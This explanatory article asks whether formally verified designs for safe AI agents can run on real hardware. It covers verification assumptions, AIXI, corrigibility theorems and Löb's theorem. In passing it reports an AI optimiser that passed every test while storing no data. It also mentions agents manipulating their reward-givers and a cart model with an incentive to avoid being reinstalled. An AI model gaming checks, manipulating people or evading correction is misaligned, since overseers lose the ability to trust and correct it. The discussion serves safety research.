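# Can formally verified designs for safe goal-directed AI be built on real hardware and software?

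## What would it mean to build a formally verified safe agent?

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof or a sound algorithm to show that a system meets a mathematical statement of how it should behave. An algorithm is sound if it never approves a system that violates the statement. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and controllers in this way. AI safety researchers have written mathematical descriptions of agents that pursue goals without doing harm. A formally verified safe agent would combine these two lines of work. It would choose its own actions and come with a proof that those actions stay within limits people have set.

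A delivery cart in a warehouse is a simple example of such a machine. The cart chooses its own route and speed, and it must never hit a wall. A proof that the cart obeys this rule depends on many assumptions that the proof itself cannot establish, even though the rule is short and a warehouse is far simpler than a city street.

### Agents, specifications and environment models

A goal-directed system, or agent, chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective. The cart is an agent because it compares routes by how soon it expects each to bring a parcel to its destination. The label is harder to apply when nobody wrote the objective down, as with a trained neural network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for such cases. A system is goal-directed towards some numerical score of outcomes to the extent that assuming it optimises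 that score predicts its behaviour better than chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse can turn towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it turns towards the cheese four times in five, the best goal-seeking model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum.

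*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) treats any such number as a measure of how well a formal model fits the system, and disputes that it is an objective property of the system. The dispute matters little for the cart, because a proof about walls concerns where the cart goes, however its controller is best described. It matters more for designs whose safety theorem assumes that the machine optimises a particular objective, because the theorem applies only if the machine does so.

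A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour is acceptable. For the cart, it could require that the distance to the nearest wall always be greater than zero. An environment model is the mathematical description of the surroundings that a proof assumes, including where the walls stand, how quickly the cart slows when it brakes, and how far off its rangefinder can be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this a world model and uses it, with a specification and a verifier, to define a "guaranteed safe" AI system.

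In their formal version, the environment model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. It returns a set so that a modeller who does not know how slippery the floor is can cover a range of values. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (a rule that picks actions from the history so far) and a model *m*. For the cart, that number could be the probability of finishing a shift without touching a wall. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible. Because ψ depends on the model as well as the policy, the same cart can get a different number under a different *m*.

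### Proof and testing

Suppose the cart's controller reads two 32-bit numbers, one for speed and one for distance. There are 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than five centuries. A proof covers them all at once because it holds for an arbitrary speed and distance, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle. The project behind seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs out of each other's memory), makes the traditional point that proof can show the absence of bugs, while testing can show only their presence.

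Tests can support conclusions about untested behaviour, but only with extra assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles if conditions stay the same, but they may not, because human drivers could grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, similarly discuss fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing gives assurance on the assumption that the program in use never reaches a state that it did not reach during the fuzzing. They consider the chance of this assumption holding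 for any non-trivial program vanishingly small.

Proofs rest on assumptions too, and the first is that the software checking them works correctly. A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel is the small part that checks every step, so a false proof can get through only if the kernel is faulty, even if the rest of the assistant has bugs. This lets people accept proofs that are far too long to read. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can accept even a proof found by an opaque AI system without trusting that system.

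The kernel is part of the trusted base, meaning everything that a proof does not establish but that must be right for it to hold of the real system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes this base for a real product. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches. The seL4 proofs also assume that the hardware works as its formal model predicts and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. This is a long list for a proof, though short for an operating system. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, as saying that it took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and left reviewers with the rest.

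### From a wish to a moving machine

A claim that the cart is safe has to pass through several descriptions of the cart before it reaches the cart.

| Layer | In the cart | What can go wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Human intent | The owner wants parcels delivered and no damage | The owner has never thought about some of the cases |
| Specification | Distance to every wall stays above zero | It omits people, shelves and parcels |
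| Environment model | A map, a braking rate, a bound on sensor error | The floor is wet, or someone has moved a wall |
| Abstract agent | "Take the fastest route that the model predicts to be safe" | The rule may call for unlimited computation |
| Algorithm | A search over a finite set of routes, with a time limit | The shortcuts may void the theorem about the rule |
| Source code | A program in C | A programmer makes a mistake |
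| Machine code | The compiler's output | The compiler changes what the program does |
| Processor | The chip that runs the code | The chip departs from its manual |
| Physical device | Motors, brakes, rangefinder, battery | A brake pad wears out |

Engineers connect the middle layers by refinement, the relation in which everything a concrete system can do is also permitted by a more abstract one. Write B(*x*) for the set of all behaviours that a description *x* allows in the modelled surroundings. The aim is then a chain of inclusions:

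B(machine code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ B(algorithm) ⊆ B(abstract agent) ⊆ acceptable behaviour

If each inclusion has a proof, the machine code cannot drive the cart into a modelled wall, and nobody has to reason about walls and machine instructions at the same time. If even one inclusion lacks a proof, the proof about the abstract agent does not show that the machine code is safe.

At the two ends of the table, nobody can write an inclusion between a specification and what the owner wants, or between a processor model and the physical chip, because the owner's wishes and the chip are not mathematical objects. An engineer can prove things about a processor's design, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that even a detailed formal account of a processor's instructions is still an idealised model, as errors in manufactured chips regularly show. The evidence for these two links has to come from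 asking people what they want and from measuring the hardware.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

Every theorem about a real system therefore has the form "if the trusted base works as assumed, and the real surroundings do only what the environment model allows, then the system meets the specification." A careful modeller makes the condition on the surroundings easier to satisfy by having the model allow more than will ever happen, for example by assuming the most slippery floor that the warehouse could have. A cart designed for that floor has to move more slowly.

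In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write verified programs that check the answers of untrusted solvers. The stated guarantee is that a certified property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a specification frozen in advance, and assuming only the items in a published list. The paper acknowledges that people can freeze a wrong specification. Review and testing can reveal errors in it, but no proof can show that it is right.

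When a real system violates one of a theorem's conditions, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that system. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with Rowhammer, an attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. Formal models of software generally assume that a cell changes only when the program writes to it. A successful attack on a verified system doesn't refute the proof, because the proof is about the model, while the claim that the real system is secure is empirical. People outside the field easily overlook these conditions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages on which seL4 appeared alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why its proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported spending about a week working out what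 seL4's main theorem means.

An unreliable premise can also weaken a guarantee without destroying it, as when a small chance of error at each step adds up over a day. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a proof covers *n* steps and the environment model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the cart makes ten decisions a second over an eight-hour shift, it takes 288,000 steps, and with ε at one in a million the bound is about 0.75. The cart may do much better than that, since a wrong model need not lead to a collision, but the proof alone supports no higher figure.

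### Three gaps, one of which a proof can close

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a notation that sorts these failures by where they arise. They write about software that AI coding agents produce, but a controller for an agent is software too, and the scheme carries over. *I* is the intent of the people with a stake in the system. *R* is the recorded requirements, which approximate *I*. *W* is the real world, and *M* is the model of it that the developers assume. *P* is the implementation. An evaluator *E*, which may be a test suite, a reviewer or a proof checker, accepts *P* when

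E(P, R, M) = pass.

What people want to know is whether *P* satisfies *I* in *W*. Neither *I* nor *W* appears in the formula.

The evaluation gap is the possibility that *E* accepts *P* even though *P* violates *R* in some situation that *M* allows. For example, the cart's tests may never have included a sharp turn at full speed. A sound proof closes this gap for a fixed *R* and *M* if the proof kernel and the rest of the trusted base are correct.

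The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*. A cart can meet every requirement about walls and still knock down a worker or never leave its dock. The model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*, as when the map shows an open aisle where someone has put up a glass partition. Neither the worker nor the partition affects the validity of a proof that the cart meets *R* under *M*. Verified systems in use have both gaps. seL4 warns that users may expect kernel behaviour that its proved properties do not capture.

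Krentsel and colleagues report a case in which both gaps occurred together. An AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under names and returns it on request. The optimised program had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it saved none of the data it received. It kept only a seed number, from which it regenerated the benchmark's predictable data on demand. The requirements did not state that a store must store what clients give it (Krentsel and colleagues admit that this had not occurred to them), and the benchmark's data did not resemble real data. Fixing one fault would not have fixed the other, and a machine-checked proof against the same *R* and *M* would not have helped with either.

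They argue that in an open and changing world no one can generally certify that either of these outer gaps is closed. People know more about what they want than they can state, and they revise it when they see a system at work, so no one can write a complete list of acceptable behaviour. Reasoning within *M* also cannot establish that *M* leaves out nothing important, because that is a claim about what lies outside *M*. A more detailed model has the same limit. They allow exceptions where both intent and world are tightly bounded. For example, *R* and *M* can completely capture what people want from an 8-bit adder if all they want is the right sum, modulo 256, for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs under the fixed rules of Boolean logic. The exception no longer applies if someone also cares about the adder's timing, power use or temperature. People disagree about how far engineers can narrow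 the two gaps for something like a cart.

The boundary between the gaps can move. Krentsel and colleagues count the step from source code to deployed behaviour among the things that *M* assumes, so a compiler that mistranslates the cart's program is a model gap. If engineers prove the compiler correct, that step becomes part of what the evaluator checks. Carrying a proof further down the table thus turns assumptions about the world into theorems, but only as far as the processor's design. The proof doesn't cover the manufactured chip, so the model gap remains.

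### Computable, faithful, safe

Discussions of verified agents often conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether any computer could run the design. In some of the most general proposals, the agent learns about its surroundings by exact Bayesian induction, weighing every candidate theory of the world by how well it fits the data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is typically intractable. A warehouse cart that had to do this before each turn would never finish the calculation. Mathematics alone can settle this first question. If the answer is no, the design's safety theorem is still true but applies to no real machine, unless someone proves a version for an approximation that can run.

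Another question is whether engineers can implement a computable design faithfully, so that the machine code does only what the design permits. The seL4 proof is strong evidence that they can for a system of its size. But a faithful implementation also reproduces the design's faults, so a machine that perfectly implements a rule that ignores glass will drive into glass every time.

Whether a faithful implementation is safe in the world depends on the requirement and model gaps, so success in verifying compilers and kernels does not establish that an agent is safe. An agent may also be safe even if engineers fail to verify all of it. For example, a cart with an unverified and even faulty route planner may still never touch a wall if a small verified device can overrule the planner and brake in time.

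## Which formal designs for safe agents exist, and can any of them be computed?

Formal designs for agents range from ones that no computer could ever run to ones that engineers already use for narrow tasks. A task is uncomputable if no program can do it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. A computable task can still be intractable, meaning that a program for it exists but would take far too long. The designs also differ in what their theorems are about, and two of the best known, AIXI and logical induction, have no theorem about safety. Safety researchers study AIXI as a model of how a very capable agent would act, and logical induction as a model of how a careful reasoner would form beliefs.

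### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for surroundings about which it knows nothing in advance. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that outputs an action in each cycle and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its aim is the largest total reward over its lifetime. Every program *q* that could generate the observations and rewards counts as a hypothesis about the world, with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Programs that contradict what the agent has seen drop out. AIXI then follows the policy *p* with the largest value of

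V(p) = Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (the reward that p would collect from now on if q were the world).

Suppose only two programs remain for the warehouse cart. A 10-bit program describes an open aisle, and a 13-bit program describes the same aisle with a glass partition. (Real programs of this kind would be far longer.) The cart treats the open aisle as eight times as likely. If getting through earns 1 point, hitting the glass loses 5 and waiting earns nothing, driving on has an expected value of (8 × 1 − 5)/9, or about 0.33, so the cart drives on. If hitting the glass loses 10 points, the expected value is negative and the cart waits, but nothing besides the rewards keeps this agent from risking a collision.

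According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular warehouse. Hutter himself observed that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who give them out. He considered this a problem with any intelligence superior to humans.

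AIXI is uncomputable because the sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce their next output. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the weighted mixture of worlds is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach each of its values from below without knowing how close it has come, but the agent that plans with this mixture is not. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that even a device that answered every halting question may be unable to choose exactly the best action. The paper favours a variant called reflective AIXI, for which a randomised program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it is also missing from its own list of possible worlds, so it cannot reason about changes to its own code.

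### The cost of AIXItl

Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program must propose an action and output a number *w*, an estimate of its future reward. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the programs it has accepted and takes the action with the highest *w*. An inflated estimate would therefore win, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a formal proof that *w* never exceeds their true value V. It finds these programs before its first decision by checking whether each string of *l*_P bits is such a proof.

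The resulting theorem is that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of at most *l*_P bits. It does not cover programs that act well but whose merits have no proof that short.

The computation time per decision grows as *t*·2^*l*. With *l* at 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidate programs. Even at one step per program, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 1.3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, for one decision. Each additional bit doubles the time. To decide within about a second, the machine would have to limit *l* to 60 bits.

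This estimate is too high in one respect, because AIXItl runs only the programs for which it has found a proof. But the search for proofs takes on the order of *l*_P²·2^(*l*_P) steps, and Hutter expects *l*_P to be much larger than *l*. Even with proofs of only 200 bits, the search would take the same machine about 2 × 10³⁹ years. Hutter concluded that a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best.

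Twenty-three years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still describe the known approximations of AIXI as impractical. But they suggest that training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor, with planning software around the model supplying the rest. They call it an open question how far modern agents fit this description.

### What an approximation loses

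Even if a modern agent approximates AIXI, theorems about AIXI don't automatically apply to it. Suppose an ideal cart always takes the route with the highest expected score, and it provably never enters an aisle where people are working. The proof relies on the clear aisle scoring 0.70 and the occupied aisle 0.65. A real cart can only estimate these scores. If each estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, the clear aisle gets at least 0.68 and the occupied one at most 0.67, so the cart still chooses correctly. If the error can reach 0.03, the clear aisle may get 0.67 and the occupied one 0.68, and the cart would then enter the occupied aisle.

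The system is certain to still choose the safe option only if twice its largest error is smaller than the gap between that option and the best unsafe one. An engineer therefore needs a proven limit on the error of the system that will run. A proof that the error shrinks to zero with unlimited computing time doesn't provide that limit.

The limit must also apply to the right quantity. Suppose the ideal cart earns 1 point for each of 1,000 deliveries, and the penalty for a collision is 1 point. An approximation that provably earns 99 per cent as much may lose 10 points, so it could have ten collisions. If the penalty is 1,000 points, limiting the expected loss to 10 points keeps the chance of a collision to 1 per cent or less. But the approximation must then be accurate to within 10 points even though losses can run to thousands.

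### Logical induction

A real agent often has to act before its calculations finish. The cart may have to guess whether its search will find a way round a blocked aisle. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with such guesses, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If it is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before working it out.

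They replace this demand with one about markets. The probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A sequence of daily price lists is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Many useful properties follow from this condition. For example, if a price swung for ever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must eventually settle. Logical inductors also learn to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided no efficient method can predict such digits.

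Unlike AIXI, logical induction is computable, but it doesn't choose actions. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, merges them into one firm with less weight on those further down the list, and each day finds prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. Garrabrant and colleagues still call it "ultimately impractical". They don't specify its running time, because that depends on the order of the list.

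They also prove that no general error limit of the kind the cart needs can exist. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of a dollar. A computer could then search for a proof of a statement while watching its price. The prices of unprovable statements never approach a dollar, so a price outside the margin after that day would show that no proof exists. The computer could therefore decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. A limit may still exist for some restricted class of statements.

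### Corrigibility

A corrigible agent accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed five criteria for such an agent in *Corrigibility* (2015). It should shut down when people ask, should not stop them from pressing the shutdown button, and should not try to get the button pressed. It should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The researchers studied a method of making an agent indifferent to shutdown, found that it met only some of the criteria, and left the problem open.

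*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of rewards cannot meet all five requirements for corrigibility in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to overwrite its own rewards, and disasters that the reward signal wrongly scores as good. Nayebi instead proposes five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that a gain on the task cannot make up for a breach of safety.

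The main theorem concerns a game of one round, in which the agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. An agent that maximises the weighted sum perfectly always waits, never lies and leaves the switch alone. For an agent that has learned its scores from data, Nayebi gives an explicit limit:

probability of failure ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned sum, ε_ctrl is how far the agent's choice falls short of the best one, and C depends on the weights. With weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, a task score between −1 and 1, and the most favourable penalty for irreversible effects that the theorem allows, C is exactly 1. The sum runs from −27 to 16, and if both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 5 per cent.

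That is a real transfer theorem, but it requires very accurate learned scores. Suppose the cart plays a new round of this game at each of the 288,000 decisions in its shift. Even if it always picks the action with the best learned score, the largest error in any possible situation would have to be below 9 × 10⁻⁹ to keep the total of these limits under 1 per cent. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which is an average, and a learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare situation.

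Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves, but the theorem is of little use for agents that need to plan ahead. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one round later counts compared with an immediate one. The theorem requires each of three safety margins, which come from the gaps between the weights, to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest size the weighted sum can have. Under Nayebi's definitions the smallest margin is at most S/5, so γ must be below 1/11 for any choice of weights. Agents that plan ahead usually have a γ close to 1. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also contains a factor that grows more than elevenfold with each round and exceeds two billion after ten rounds.

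Computing the scores is a separate problem. The score for truthfulness compares the agent's messages with the true state of the world, which the agent cannot fully observe. For language models, Nayebi suggests substitutes such as checking statements against retrieved documents, but acknowledges that agents working for hours with software tools will need richer data.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, one can construct an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program halts, so a universal checker would solve the halting problem. This doesn't prevent engineers from proving a particular agent safe, the way the seL4 team proved a particular kernel correct.

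A limit on the number of steps removes the halting problem, and Nayebi states that a randomised check for zero risk then takes only polynomial time. This is hard to accept as stated, because such a check would also solve a problem for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. An agent could set the variables of a logical formula by tossing coins and misbehave if the formula comes out true. Checking whether it ever misbehaves would then reveal whether any setting makes the formula true. A practical check would probably have to tolerate very rare violations.

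### Regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research programme on AI alignment, centres on regret bounds. An agent's regret is the expected reward of the best policy for its actual environment, minus the expected reward of the agent, which has to learn what that environment is. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret for every environment in some class. For example, if the bound is √T points over T deliveries, the agent's regret is at most 100 points over 10,000 deliveries, or 0.01 points per delivery, and at most 1,000 points over a million deliveries, or 0.001 points per delivery.

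Many such bounds assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter gave the counterexample of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is flat, when it is too late to learn about recharging. Similarly, if one of two identical-looking ramps ends in a drop, a cart has no guaranteed way to choose the safe one without outside help. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy lets the agent hand occasional decisions to an advisor and derives a regret bound without assuming that mistakes are recoverable. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

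Kosoy asks for computationally efficient algorithms as well as low regret, because a regret bound has no practical value if no machine can compute the agent's actions. Hutter uses encryption to show that a problem can require few observations but a lot of computing time. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI needs very little further information to recover the text, because a short program can find the key's prime factors. That program is extremely slow, but the theory of AIXI doesn't count computing time, only observations.

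No design for a general agent yet combines formal safety guarantees with practical computation. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret bounds for environment models that allow a set of probability distributions for each decision. An agent with such a model can cope with surroundings that the model describes only partly. Their paper doesn't address computational efficiency.

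### Guaranteed safe AI

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues does not restrict how an agent works internally. The agent can be an opaque neural network, provided that a verifier can show that it meets a specification under a model of its environment. The amount of computation needed therefore depends on the specification, environment model and verifier, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

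Level 0 for environment models means having no model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. For specifications, level 0 means having no specification, level 3 is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, and level 7 is a complete statement of everything that people might want.

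The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover every case if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time, level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

Some combinations are already practical. A cart with a hand-written rule about walls, an audited map and a sound proof would reach level 3 for the rule and the map, and level 9 for the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point to similar existing work on aircraft controllers and collision avoidance for robots. Their more ambitious examples, such as household robots and medical diagnosis, only outline what a specification and model would have to contain. They expect models built up from physics to have "immense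 computational complexity". For models learned from data, they hope that neural networks and repeated sampling can make approximate Bayesian induction tractable, but many of the guarantees for these methods hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

Delgrange (2026) explains in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* why exact methods fail in open environments. Reactive synthesis, which constructs a controller that is correct by design, needs an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search of its states. On a warehouse floor with 10,000 squares, a cart and one worker have 10⁸ possible combinations of positions, and a cart and ten workers have 10⁴⁴.

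Delgrange proposes that agents learn a smaller model of their environment and continually measure its abstraction error, which is how far the model's behaviour differs from the real environment's. A guarantee about the model could then carry over to the real environment with a known loss. Current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data do not change or that the agent has already explored everything. In Delgrange's example, a delivery agent trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the agent had better data. The paper is a research proposal, and the complete system does not yet exist.

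| Design | What the theorem is about | What it establishes | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Reward averaged over all computable environments | No agent has a higher expected average | Uncomputable |
| AIXItl | Reward estimates of programs within limits on length, time and proof size | No such program has a higher proved estimate | Computable but intractable: up to *t*·2^*l* per decision, after a still longer search for proofs |
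| Logical induction | Probabilities of mathematical statements | No efficient trader can profit without limit, and every probability settles | Computable but impractical, with no general limit on the error at a given time |
| Corrigibility, one round | An agent with five weighted scores and an off switch | It waits for approval and tells the truth, with a limit on failure if the scores are slightly wrong | Practical if accurate scores are available |
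| Corrigibility, many rounds | The same agent, with the ability to copy itself | A limit on failure, but only if γ is below 1/11 | Needs the same scores plus planning, and the limit soon becomes too weak to use |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Learning agents in a given class of environments | A limit on the reward lost through learning | Depends on the class, with no efficient algorithm for general environments |
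| Guaranteed safe AI | Any agent, under a stated environment model | The agent meets a stated specification, often with a limit on the probability of failure | Practical for narrow controllers, intractable or unknown for open surroundings |

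## Can an agent be proved safe if it can change its own code and hardware?

Most theorems about agents assume that only actions, observations and rewards pass between the agent and its environment, which is not true of any real computer. AIXI is defined this way, and so is the abstract cart that picks a route from a map. A real cart's controller is a chip bolted to the chassis. A technician can reinstall its software, and the cart may be able to do so itself if it can send commands over the warehouse network. A proof that the program is safe is useful only while the chip still runs that program.

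### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent with such a boundary dualistic and an agent without one embedded. A person playing a video game is close to dualistic, because they see the game only through the screen, act on it only through the controller, and might even hold the whole game in mind. An embedded agent has no such fixed channels. It is smaller than the world it reasons about, is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, and can examine and alter itself.

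An agent embedded in the world is too small to store a full description of it, which alone undermines many guarantees for learning agents. The usual theorems about Bayesian agents, for example, assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's size matters less for the proof about the cart and the walls, because its model needs only an upper limit on braking distance.

The agent's lack of control over its own memory is harder to handle. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe an agent whose code and memory the environment can rewrite. At each step the current program π_t proposes a next program π′, which may be identical to itself. The environment then determines the program π_{t+1} that will actually run. The value of a program is

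V(π_t) = Σ over π′ of π_t(π′) × Σ over π_{t+1} of ρ(π_{t+1} | history) × [γ_t·u + V(π_{t+1})],

where ρ is the environment model, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on that step. The last term is the value of whatever program the environment leaves in memory, which need not be the one that the agent proposed.

Suppose a short route earns the cart 10 points and a long one earns 9. The short route passes a service bay, where there is a 10 per cent chance that a technician will reinstall the factory software. The current program would earn 100 points over the rest of the shift, and the factory software would earn 60. A dualistic cart ignores the possible reinstallation, so it compares 110 with 109 and takes the short route. An embedded cart includes it, which lowers the short route's value to 10 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 106, so it takes the long one. The more accurate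 model gives the cart a reason to avoid technicians, which corrigibility research tries to prevent.

Orseau and Ring then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so the formula contains only ρ and no separate choice by the agent. The designers' only free choice is an initial program of limited length. In their example, the world is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent is a patch of cells that scores a point for every step in which a pattern at its centre survives. Other patterns can drift in and destroy it. A safety proof for such an agent would have to be about the rules of the whole grid, because the agent may soon have no clear edge. Orseau and Ring concede that people know far too little about the actual universe's ρ to solve the equation.

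An environment with access to an agent's code can treat that agent differently from all others. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward. So no embedded agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. Any general guarantee has to exclude some environments by assumption.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

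An agent that can install new software has to judge a program that will act later and may plan better than it does. The agent can't check each of the program's actions in advance, because a better planner will find actions that the agent never considered. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to a driver who plans a route through a new city but doesn't plan each step. The agent needs a general reason to trust the new program, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the reasons available.

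Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Adding "φ is false" to T then gives a larger theory that proves T has no proof of φ. T has no proof of φ exactly when this larger theory is consistent, so the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory is inconsistent, which means that "φ is false" contradicts T and so T proves φ.

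Now suppose the cart acts only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Its makers offer a new program that searches faster but uses the same rule and the same T. Before installing it, the cart must prove that everything the new program will do is safe.

1. From the new program's source code, the cart can prove that if the new program performs action *a*, then T proves Safe(*a*).
2. The cart needs the conclusion that if the new program performs *a*, then *a* is safe.
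3. The natural way to get there is □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), the claim that T's proofs about *a* can be relied on.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this third statement only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it proved the statement for every action, it would prove that driving into a wall is safe. The cart can therefore approve the new program only by proving in advance that each action the program might take is safe, which the new program was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

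The cart could accept a successor that uses a weaker theory, which T can prove reliable. But that successor can approve only a program that uses an even weaker one. If the makers start with a chain of ten theories, each of which can prove the next reliable, the cart can replace itself nine times. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with bounded resources, so the difficulty remains even when computing power is finite.

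An agent can instead trust its successors without proof, but this leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the cart must charge its battery at some point, but any time will do. At 9:00 it reasons that its 9:01 program will act only if charging is sure to happen eventually. It trusts that program, concludes that charging will happen, and does nothing. The 9:01 program reasons the same way, as does every program after it, so the cart never charges. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived both failures in one logical model of an agent that treats its future versions as part of the environment, and argued that the problems extend beyond that model.

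Löb's theorem can lead an agent to a bad choice even when no successor is involved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's theory can establish all of this, so it proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable." By Löb's theorem, it then proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

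### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program. According to *Gödel Machines*, its initial software includes a utility function, axioms that describe the hardware and the initial code, and a program that searches for proofs. When the search program finds a proof that a rewrite is useful, the machine makes it. The machine can also replace the search program, whereas Hutter's AIXItl has a fixed one. A survey of AI research titled *2006* (2007) adds that the machine can describe its own software without circularity, and that each rewrite can be globally optimal for the utility function, even if it destroys the search program.

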